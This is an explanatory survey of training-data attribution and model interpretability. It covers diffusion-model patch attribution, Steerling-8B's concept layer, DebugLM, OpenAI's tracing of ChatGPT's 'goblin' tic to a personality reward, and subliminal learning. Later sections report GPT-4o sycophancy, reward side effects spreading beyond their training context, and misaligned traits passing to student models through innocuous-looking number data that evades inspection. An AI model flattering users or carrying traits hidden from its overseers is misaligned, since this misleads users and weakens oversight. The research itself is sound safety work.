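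For each of 60 pictures, the team also removed the top 1,000 training images and retrained the model. On a set of 5,000 small photos, the new pictures differed from the originals by a median distance of 8.43 for the patch method, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP similarity. Each removal took out a fifth of that set, so the test gives little evidence of whether the method can find a few important images among millions.

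Since the method doesn't use the model, it gives a picture the same scores whichever model produced it. Zhao and colleagues call it a "principled guess" about how the data might have influenced the output. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* cites earlier findings that even differently built models tend to produce similar images if they learned from the same data, which makes the guess more plausible. Still, the method can't detect when a training image influenced one model's output but not another's.

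Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method could help with copyright complaints against companies that keep their models secret. The person complaining would also need the training data, though, because a patch's weight depends on how well all the other patches match. An illustrator could compare one drawing with a Midjourney picture, but couldn't calculate the drawing's share of the influence without Midjourney's other training images.

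### What is missing for text-to-image systems

The patch theory doesn't yet explain the output of a system like Stable Diffusion or Qwen-Image. Its formula doesn't include the prompt, so it can't explain why "a castle at night" and "a castle at noon" give different pictures from the same starting noise. These systems also work on compressed pictures, where a patch of numbers doesn't correspond simply to a patch of pixels, and they rely heavily on attention. The 0.77 on CIFAR10 suggests that attention changes the result without replacing the mosaic entirely, but that model made pictures of only 32×32 pixels. Putting a rider on top of a horse requires coordination across the whole picture, which a theory of independent patches does little to explain.

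The formula is also hard to apply to large training sets because it has to add up every patch in the training data, as Neogi and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. CIFAR10's 50,000 training images contain about 51 million patches, and LAION-400M has 8,000 times as many images, most of them larger. Neogi and Iqbal try a simpler description from physics, with only a few parameters, and find that it predicts how distant pixels become related as a model generates handwritten digits. But it describes general behaviour and doesn't connect a generated image to particular training images.

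*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to diffusion models that work with separate symbols, such as words, instead of continuous pixel values. For masked diffusion, in which a model fills in hidden tokens, the paper concludes that locality and equivariance are not enough to explain how the model generalises in terms of how it removes the masks.

### Near-copies of training images

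Text-to-image models sometimes produce a near-exact copy of a training image. Wang and colleagues cite studies of this copying by groups under Nicholas Carlini and Gowthami Somepalli, and treat it as a separate problem from tracing ordinary outputs, which usually differ from any one training image.

In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, the perfect solution predicts a near-copy, with a single training image taking all the weight across the whole picture. In an ordinary picture, different regions come to match patches from different training images. The patch formula therefore works well for new pictures but is unsuitable for a model that has memorised a training image.

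Resemblance is also much stronger evidence of a training source when the generated image is a near-copy. If a generated picture has the same bus, passers-by and reflections as a training photo, coincidence is hardly plausible, whereas two photos of a red bus may look alike just because buses look alike. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about which copy the model learned from, since a popular photo may appear in the training data many times, with different crops and captions.

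A counterfactual test would have to remove every copy of the training image, as with the thousand pages about boiling water, and the generated near-copy should then disappear. Ordinary generated pictures change less. In the MSCOCO experiment, removing the 500 photos ranked highest by unlearning with EK-FAC lowered the average similarity between the old and new pictures only from 0.79 to 0.72.

High attribution scores are not evidence of copying, because some training images will rank highest for any picture, however original. Liu and colleagues warn that their scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation. To show that a model copied a photo, someone would have to compare the photo and the output directly. An attribution score could help find the photo among millions.

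## Steerling-8B: training a language model to expose its concepts

Researchers use OLMoTrace, influence functions and unlearning to explain models that developers trained only to produce good outputs. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI models, instead trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, so that users can connect each passage it writes with words in the prompt, named concepts and similar training text (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). If the model writes about a penalty kick, for example, the explanation might include the word "referee" in the prompt, the concept "football" and some web pages about the rules of the game. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

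### The case against explaining a finished model

Madsen and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a faithful explanation of an ordinary model, because its training rewarded only good predictions. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in the network's internal signals. If a probe detects "football" with 99% accuracy, the signals contain information about football, but the model may not use it. Sparse autoencoders break the signals up into many features, but two autoencoders with different random starting points can find different features in the same model.

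Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in the input, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. A researcher can replace the word with a blank, but an ordinary language model was not trained on text with blanks, so its output may change just because the input is unfamiliar. Madsen and colleagues also consider influence functions impractical at this scale, and they consider a model's written reasoning unreliable because it may not match the model's actual computation.

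This is a good argument about guarantees, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is wrong. Researchers can still test explanations one at a time with counterfactuals, as Yu and colleagues did by retraining.

Equally accurate models can also have contradictory explanations. Suppose two models predict loan defaults equally well, but an applicant's age raises the predicted risk in one and lowers it in the other. Madsen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Brunet and colleagues that found such opposite explanations in models with nearly the same accuracy. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Both explanations may be faithful, each to its own model. An applicant can use such an explanation to learn why one bank's model turned them down, but can't assume that it holds for loans in general.

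Guide Labs responded by fixing three things before training: the list of concepts, the stand-in for a missing word and the formula for contributions. Explanations from different training runs therefore use the same terms, but they may still differ. For example, the concept "football" could raise a token's score in one run and lower it in another. The company describes only one full-scale run, so nobody knows how much the explanations would vary between runs.

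### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes its explanations meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the explanation refers to quantities that the model uses to compute its output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output score changes when someone changes one of those quantities.
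3. Validity: the model encountered that type of change during training.
4. Interpretation: the description that people see matches what the quantity represents.
5. Coverage: the quantities account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

For instance, a probe fails on agreement because deleting the information it detects may have no effect. In an ordinary model, replacing a word with a blank fails on validity.

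A model can meet the conditions about cause and effect and still mislead people through concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. In the team's example, a quantity labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. If the model uses this quantity to choose between "he" and "she", the explanation will attribute the choice to "sports". Editing the quantity changes the output as the explanation predicts, so checking the output against those predictions would never reveal the problem.

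The definition doesn't set the tolerance or the required coverage. A model whose concepts accounted for only a tenth of its output would qualify if someone set the required coverage at 10%. The definition also applies only to particular kinds of explanation, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole network.

### Atlas: labelling the training text

A model can learn named concepts only if its training text has labels for them. Guide Labs found no library of concepts broad enough for pretraining, so it built one, called Atlas, in four steps:

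1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically a few sentences long.
2. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 tags for its subject, purpose and tone. A passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon got tags such as "video-games", "random-generation" and "how-to".
3. A program sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, and separate labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment brought the total to 33,732.
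4. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to predict these labels and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The resulting labels are fairly loose. An AI judge rated the concepts that the smaller model predicted for chunks outside its training data. Their average relevance was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Guide Labs counts a 2, or "weakly present", as a success.

The company also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each concept, it listed the words that occur unusually often in chunks with that label. Nine people looked at the lists for 100 concepts, wrote their own names for them and rated how clearly each list described a single idea. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the lists without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out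 of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team picked them.

This is good evidence that Atlas names a list of words at least as well as people do. But the study didn't involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show whether a concept inside the model means what its name suggests.

### Splitting a score into concepts

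The idea of computing an output from named concepts comes from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. Such a classifier might first predict that a bird has a hooked beak and a yellow belly, then use only these predictions to name the species. In 2024 a team including Ismail, who later led the design of Steerling's architecture, extended the idea to image generators. A short list of concepts such as "smiling" can't describe everything in a picture of a face, so they added unnamed concepts for the remaining information and trained the model to keep these separate from the named ones.

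Steerling-8B uses the same approach for text. Near the end of its computation, a language model has a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. It multiplies h by another list, W_y, to get a score for each possible token y, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steerling has an extra layer that first divides h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Kᵢ is a direction that the model has learned for named concept i, and kᵢ is the concept's activation, between 0 and 1. Uⱼ and uⱼ are the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts. The residual, ε, is whatever is left. The score for token y therefore also divides into three parts:

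score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. Here is an invented example with only three concepts, for the score of "penalty" after "The referee awarded a":

| Part | Activation | Match with "penalty" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Criminal law | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
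| Residual | – | – | 0.7 |
| Total score | | | 4.5 |

"Football" contributes most of the score. To explain a longer passage, a program adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in it.

The parts always add up exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the sum would be exact even if the concept directions were random. The residual also affects edits to a concept. If a researcher sets "football" to zero and leaves the residual unchanged, the score falls by 3.6, as expected from the table. If the program then recalculates the residual from the same h, the residual's contribution rises to 4.3 and the score returns to 4.5.

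So the split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts match their names. Madsen and colleagues measure the residual by comparing the sizes of the three parts, ignoring minus signs. In the example, the concepts' share is (4.2 + 0.4) / (4.2 + 0.4 + 0.7), or 87%. For Steerling, the concepts' share was 85.1% after pretraining and 89.3% after instruction tuning, when the residual's share was about 11%.

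The 89% figure includes the unnamed concepts. In the example, the named concepts alone have a 79% share, but the published figure for Steerling doesn't separate named from unnamed concepts. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to capture whatever the labels miss, so the named concepts could account for much less than 89% of a typical output.

The residual also seems to contain useful information. When Guide Labs removed it from a smaller test model, the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

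### Keeping the names accurate

Three extra losses shape the concept layer during training. One compares the model's concept activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the program calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once in it:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the hidden tokens in the chunk, which are the ones the model has to predict. If the activation is 0.5 at two of these tokens and zero at the others, the probability is 0.75. Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the last one penalises overlap between the two.

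To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first fed the correct labels into the concept layer instead of the model's own predictions, which could carry other information. It gradually reduced its use of the labels because users' prompts don't come with them. In a small experiment that phased out the labels completely during pretraining, a score for how well concepts match their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching about 3.7. For the full model, the company waited until a later stage to phase them out, and the final score was 3.81.

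An AI judge gives this score based on the tokens that each concept favours most. The judge would detect a "football" concept that mainly favoured words about cooking, but it might miss a small amount of information about gender, which could have a real effect without changing which tokens rank highest.

Even a perfectly named concept leaves most of the computation unexplained. The concept layer comes after 32 ordinary layers, which set the activation of "football" to 0.9, and the formula doesn't show how. The concepts are also mostly topics, which don't explain why a model makes a false statement instead of a true one. If Steerling wrote that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the explanation might list "Chinese history" and "astronomy", but it would probably list the same concepts if the model had written that the wall is not visible.

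### Teaching the model what a missing word looks like

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model for text. It learns to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, rather than only predicting the next token. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block in any order before starting the next.

Guide Labs chose this design partly to make it easier to explain which words in a prompt mattered. The model has seen the mask symbol so often that it has learned to treat it as an absence of information. Replacing "referee" with a mask therefore gives the model a familiar kind of input, which meets the validity condition. If the score of "penalty" then drops from 4.5 to 1.5, "referee" contributed 3 points. The company continued to mask prompts during instruction tuning so that the model wouldn't lose its ability to handle them.

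In practice, Steerling's explanations use a more complicated method called integrated gradients. It starts with the numbers that represent the mask, moves them in small steps towards the numbers that represent "referee", and adds up the effects on the score. In training, each token is either visible or masked, so only the two ends of this path seem to be states that the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of such states. None of the team's four interpretability measures tests these explanations. Masking the words one at a time would be a simple way to check them.

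### Finding similar training text

Guide Labs stored an embedding for each of the 11 billion chunks in the training data, which is a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. To find training text similar to a passage Steerling has written, a program averages the model's internal numbers over the passage, uses a small network to convert the average into an embedding of the same format, and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. This search can find a paraphrase that OLMoTrace would miss.

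Madsen and colleagues say that the results show similarity, not causation. The similarity also depends partly on a different model, which produced the stored embeddings.

The team tested the search index with 1,000 chunks that were already in it. The original chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the index works, but not that its results are relevant to what Steerling writes. Ai2 had an expert rate the relevance of OLMoTrace's results, and a similar study would help here.

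### What interpretability costs

To measure how much the concept layer harms performance, Guide Labs trained many smaller next-token and masked models, with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed change in how quickly the loss falls with more computing power, and that the penalty doesn't grow with scale.

Guide Labs didn't train an equivalent of Steerling-8B without the concept layer, so the claim that the penalty stays fixed at this size rests on extrapolation. The experiments cover the reported three orders of magnitude of training compute only if Steerling-8B is included. The compute budgets of the small models with concepts differ by a factor of about 31, and those of the models without concepts by about 17. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72.

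The team also found that interpretability improved with scale. In the small models, as computing power increased, concept predictions became more accurate, the residual shrank and concepts matched their names better. From this trend, the team predicted that concepts would account for 91.5% of Steerling's scores, but they accounted for 87.6% before instruction tuning. Before that tuning, named and unnamed concepts also overlapped less than predicted, but the measure of overlap nearly doubled during it.

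The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest test models and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be under 1% in the largest models if the number of concepts stays the same, but they also hope to reach millions of concepts. With Steerling's current design, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, so the company would have to compress them.

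On seven benchmarks, Steerling's base version averaged 51.6, about 10% below the average of six models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and much lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After instruction tuning, the gap widened to 26%, with Steerling averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks and five other models averaging about 45. None of the comparison models is newer than 2025. They differ from Steerling in their training data and design, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance.

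### Changing a concept to test an explanation

Testing these explanations counterfactually requires changing a concept while the model generates text. Guide Labs did this by adding the concept's direction to the model's activations. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team applied their directions. Naming the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than adding its direction.

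The company then trained the model to respond to such changes. An AI judge's rating of how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and fluency rose from 0.97 to 1.06. But the team adds the direction in the ordinary layers below the concept layer, so the improvement doesn't show that the contributions in the formula are right.

In a less encouraging outside test, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling-8B to spot medical hazards in 400 patient cases. It found 51 of the 144 hazards. They then edited the concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Among cases written by a physician, their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Editing random concepts corrected 26 and undid 29, and the difference between the two kinds of edit was not statistically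 significant. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards.

Basu and colleagues attribute their result to the concept layer being almost inactive, since 99.92% of its activations were below 0.01. This explanation is doubtful because the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that the final design allows. The result still counts against the idea that people can correct Steerling's mistakes by editing its concepts. However, the study came out in March 2026, five months before Guide Labs' paper, and may have used a version without the extra training.

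### DebugLM: training a model to name a dataset

A developer can also train a model to report where its answers come from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each fine-tuning dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. They trained the model on every example in two forms, one with only the question and answer, and one with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can then add the marker to any question to see a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

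The experiments used five datasets, including medical advice, facts about invented authors, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, DebugLM identified the correct dataset for 95.9% of new questions. A classifier, a smaller model trained only to recognise the datasets, scored 98.0%. Even matching answers to the training text by shared words scored 94.4%, so these datasets are fairly easy to tell apart.

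When the team turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and asked for only a letter as the answer, DebugLM still named the right dataset in most cases, while the other methods did much worse and scored close to zero on one dataset. Mo and colleagues conclude that DebugLM connects tags with knowledge instead of writing style. But the other methods seem to have received only the answer, and a single letter contains almost nothing to recognise. DebugLM also had the question, and a classifier that saw the question might have done just as well.

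In another test, each question required facts from two sources with different tags. The team generated ten answers per question, and both correct tags appeared somewhere among them 99.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the classifier. The test did not penalize wrong extra tags.

The method has practical limits. Developers must add the tags during training, and Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They tagged only fine-tuning data, so a fact the model learned in pretraining has no tag of its own. A dishonest developer could also train a model to give false tags.

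More fundamentally, a correct tag doesn't show that the dataset caused the answer. The separate classifier had no part in writing the answers and still identified their datasets slightly more often, so recognising a dataset doesn't require information about what produced the answer. Qwen-3-8B, the other base model, answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before the team trained it and 78.2% afterwards, yet DebugLM attributed every answer to WMDP. The model could evidently have answered most of the questions without that dataset.

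## The goblin habit: how OpenAI traced a verbal tic to a reward signal

DebugLM can only identify text that developers trained a model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own text and is scored on it, so it can pick up a habit that didn't come from any particular document. ChatGPT's habit of comparing things to goblins seems to have developed this way. A user called pants2 quoted ChatGPT as writing "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins" in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*.

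OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, attributes the goblin habit to a reward meant for one optional ChatGPT personality, called Nerdy. OpenAI traced the habit back from users' conversations to the system prompt, then the reward, and finally the fine-tuning data.

### From a complaint to a personality

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

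OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. Outsiders can't judge whether it should have, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A 175% rise could mean going from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses or from 4 to 11 per thousand.

The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Responses that used the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its relative rate:

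Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

So the average Nerdy response used the word "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread is a good reason to look at Nerdy, but it doesn't rule out a role for the internet. andreea points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the word could have come from internet culture and become frequent because of the reward.

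The figure of 78 is still only a correlation. People who choose a personality called Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games, for instance, although it's hard to believe that this explains such a large difference.

### Why the system prompt was only part of the cause

Selecting Nerdy gave the model a system prompt that described it as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The prompt told it to undercut pretension with playful language and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The part that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures, but following it could plausibly lead a model to mention goblins.

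OpenAI says that the prompt partially explained the habit. It can't be the whole explanation, since a third of the mentions came from responses without it. There is further evidence in a chart that OpenAI published with its post, which compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports these figures from it:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
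|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If the Nerdy prompt was the same for both models, it can't explain why the newer one mentioned goblins about 40 times as often, so something in training must have changed how the model responded to the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it edited the prompt between the two models, but goblin mentions also rose under the default personality.

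### Comparing scores for the same task

Because mentions of goblins seemed to increase from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that teaches a model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

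This comparison is better than the one between personalities, because the result can't come from some tasks leading to more mentions of goblins than others. It still doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, since outputs that mention goblins may also be funnier in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same outputs and scoring them again, but it doesn't report doing so.

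For explaining the habit, that gap matters less than it might seem. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whole outputs, so a word that tends to appear in high-scoring outputs becomes more common whether or not it earned the score. Even a slight preference can add up. Suppose 1% of outputs contain "goblin" and each round of training raises the odds of such an output by 10%. After 50 rounds the odds are 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as high, and 54% of outputs contain the word. (These numbers are invented, and in real training other rewards would push back.)

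The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, so it doesn't show how large the preference was. The number of datasets is also unknown. The smallest number that fits the figure is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. That result would be less surprising if OpenAI had looked through many reward signals and picked out the most lopsided. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be an implausible explanation.

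OpenAI also doesn't describe the reward. Andreea asks whether it was a separate reward model, a judge model, a style classifier or a set of human preferences. The answer would affect the explanation, because the preference for goblins could have come from human raters, or a judge model might have developed it without anyone choosing it.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward didn't obviously explain the goblins in other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions with the prompt had gone from 10 to 40 per thousand samples, mentions without it might have gone from 1 to about 4.

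This kind of spread is plausible because the same parameters produce every response, so a change that makes goblins more likely after one system prompt can easily make them more likely after another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites the goblins as a case of behaviour spreading beyond its training context, and notes that how far behaviours spread varies widely. Earlier studies it cites found that a trait can appear less often in other contexts if the training prompts describe it. The published part of the Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but did not ask for creatures, which may be one reason the creatures spread.

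But the parallel rise is also a correlation, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Anything else in the same training run that made the model chattier or more playful could have raised both sets of figures. This worry is realistic because *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that when the small model Qwen3.5-9B learned one trait, a large fraction of the changes in its other traits didn't depend on which trait the researchers had targeted.

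A counterfactual test would repeat the training run without the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI published no such run. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller-scale test of this kind. Removing one small component of a judge model's scores stopped a trait from passing to the model being trained.

The figures for released models also differ from the parallel rise in the training samples. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under the default personality. The two comparisons don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different requests, and later training may have suppressed the habit in ordinary conversations. It seems likely that the habit spread beyond Nerdy to some extent, but the effect in the released model was probably much weaker than the training samples alone would suggest.

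### From the model's outputs back into its training data

A reward can also affect a model that never receives it. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
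5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

In the fourth step, a preference becomes part of the text used as example answers. A model trained on answers containing "little goblin" learns to reproduce it like any other phrase, without the Nerdy prompt or the reward. If developers use the examples to train their next model, that model can start out with the habit and add more mentions of goblins to the next round of examples.

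OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search is convincing for the same reason as Ai2's discovery of a false knowledge cutoff in Olmo's post-training data: the output was odd enough to make a match informative. But OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found, what share of the data they made up, or how many of them an earlier model had written. The loop is therefore a likely mechanism, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how strong it is.

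### What the removals tested

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. According to the release note, as reposted by devicebase, the aim was to simplify the options and improve response quality, and Nerdy users would move to the default personality. Mentions of goblins then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

This intervention largely resolves the worry about who chose Nerdy, because the same people, presumably asking much the same questions, now got fewer goblins. But OpenAI had changed the prompt, not the reward. If former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions across ChatGPT would fall from 100 to 33.3 / 0.975, or about 34. So we would expect a drop of about two thirds however the model had come to associate the Nerdy prompt with goblins.

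GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy option. The Nerdy prompt clearly wasn't necessary for the habit, which strengthens the case that training caused it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI completed its investigation, so the habit could have come from the reward, the fine-tuning examples or both.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but the post includes no results from a model trained after these changes. If the next model rarely mentioned goblins, that would be the best evidence so far. But because OpenAI made both changes together, it still wouldn't show whether removing the reward would have been enough. The Qwen team's combined fixes for its image generator have the same drawback.

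The changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted the day before OpenAI's explanation appeared, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. According to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The ban doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, so users can run the same request both ways and count the creatures to see how well the instruction works, though this wouldn't show them where the habit came from.

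A year earlier, OpenAI had explained more tentatively why an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" that several changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the entire update, which is a good way to remove the behaviour but can't show which change caused it.

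### Could outsiders have found the cause?

Users discussed the habit online soon after GPT-5.4 came out, and Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, published a chart of creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a guess about the cause from the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a couple of human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback. He was right to suspect the feedback used in training, though OpenAI hasn't said whether human raters were involved.

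The same post shows how an outside test could mislead. Its author asked five GPT models for a creature beginning with G, ten times each. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblin mentions in 50 replies. The author took this as evidence against training on feedback as the cause, and leaned slightly more towards the idea that coding personas sometimes led the models to mention goblins. After OpenAI published its explanation, the author conceded that Alexander seemed to have been right.

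The probes were poorly suited to detecting the habit, a tendency to use goblins as metaphors when explaining other things. A model can have this tendency and still name a giraffe when someone asks for an animal. Ten replies per model is also a very small sample, since if one reply in a hundred contained a goblin, a batch of ten would contain none about 90% of the time.

While Nerdy still existed, outsiders could have run a better test by sending the same few hundred ordinary questions to ChatGPT under Nerdy and under the default personality, and counting the mentions of goblins. That would probably have exposed the connection with Nerdy, and repeating the test on older models would have suggested that training had strengthened the connection. But outsiders would have needed the outputs from reinforcement learning and their scores to identify the reward. OpenAI hasn't released that data, so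 outsiders can't check its audit either.

The goblin habit was easy to find because OpenAI could search for a word. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that most side effects of rewards will be harder to spot, such as a shift in how often a model uses its tools or how it frames an ambiguous question. OpenAI's investigation began with one of these harder cases, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI's post never explains where the overfamiliarity came from.

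## Traits passed on through number sequences: what reading the data misses

OpenAI found the goblin habit in its fine-tuning data by searching for a word, but a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model instructed to love owls could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. According to Nature Asia, a website of the journal's publisher, the researchers acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that more complex ones need further study.

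### From an animal to numbers and back

Many teams have since repeated the experiment. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt that begins "You love cats", then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program throws out any reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
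3. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same model, learns to reproduce 10,000 of the remaining replies. It never sees the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that mention cats.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives an example from a teacher model with a preference for owls. The request listed 948, 434, 908, 128, 142, 275 and 130, and the teacher added 325, 418 and 512. Someone inspecting the data would probably find nothing to object to in those numbers.

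Some numbers, such as 666 and 911, have negative associations, so when the teacher's trait is harmful, filters can also remove sequences that contain them. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a misaligned teacher, follows Cloud and colleagues in doing this. It also trains comparison students on numbers from the unmodified base model, to separate the teacher's influence from the effect of training on any numbers.

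Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait by inspecting the data. As Hadley and Gultepe report, another language model couldn't identify it, and neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so counting how often each number appears wouldn't reveal the trait either.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples instead of 10,000, and their training settings also differed.

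### Why imitating any output can pass on a trait

Transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. As Madl (2026) summarises it in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, if both models start from the same parameters, a training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

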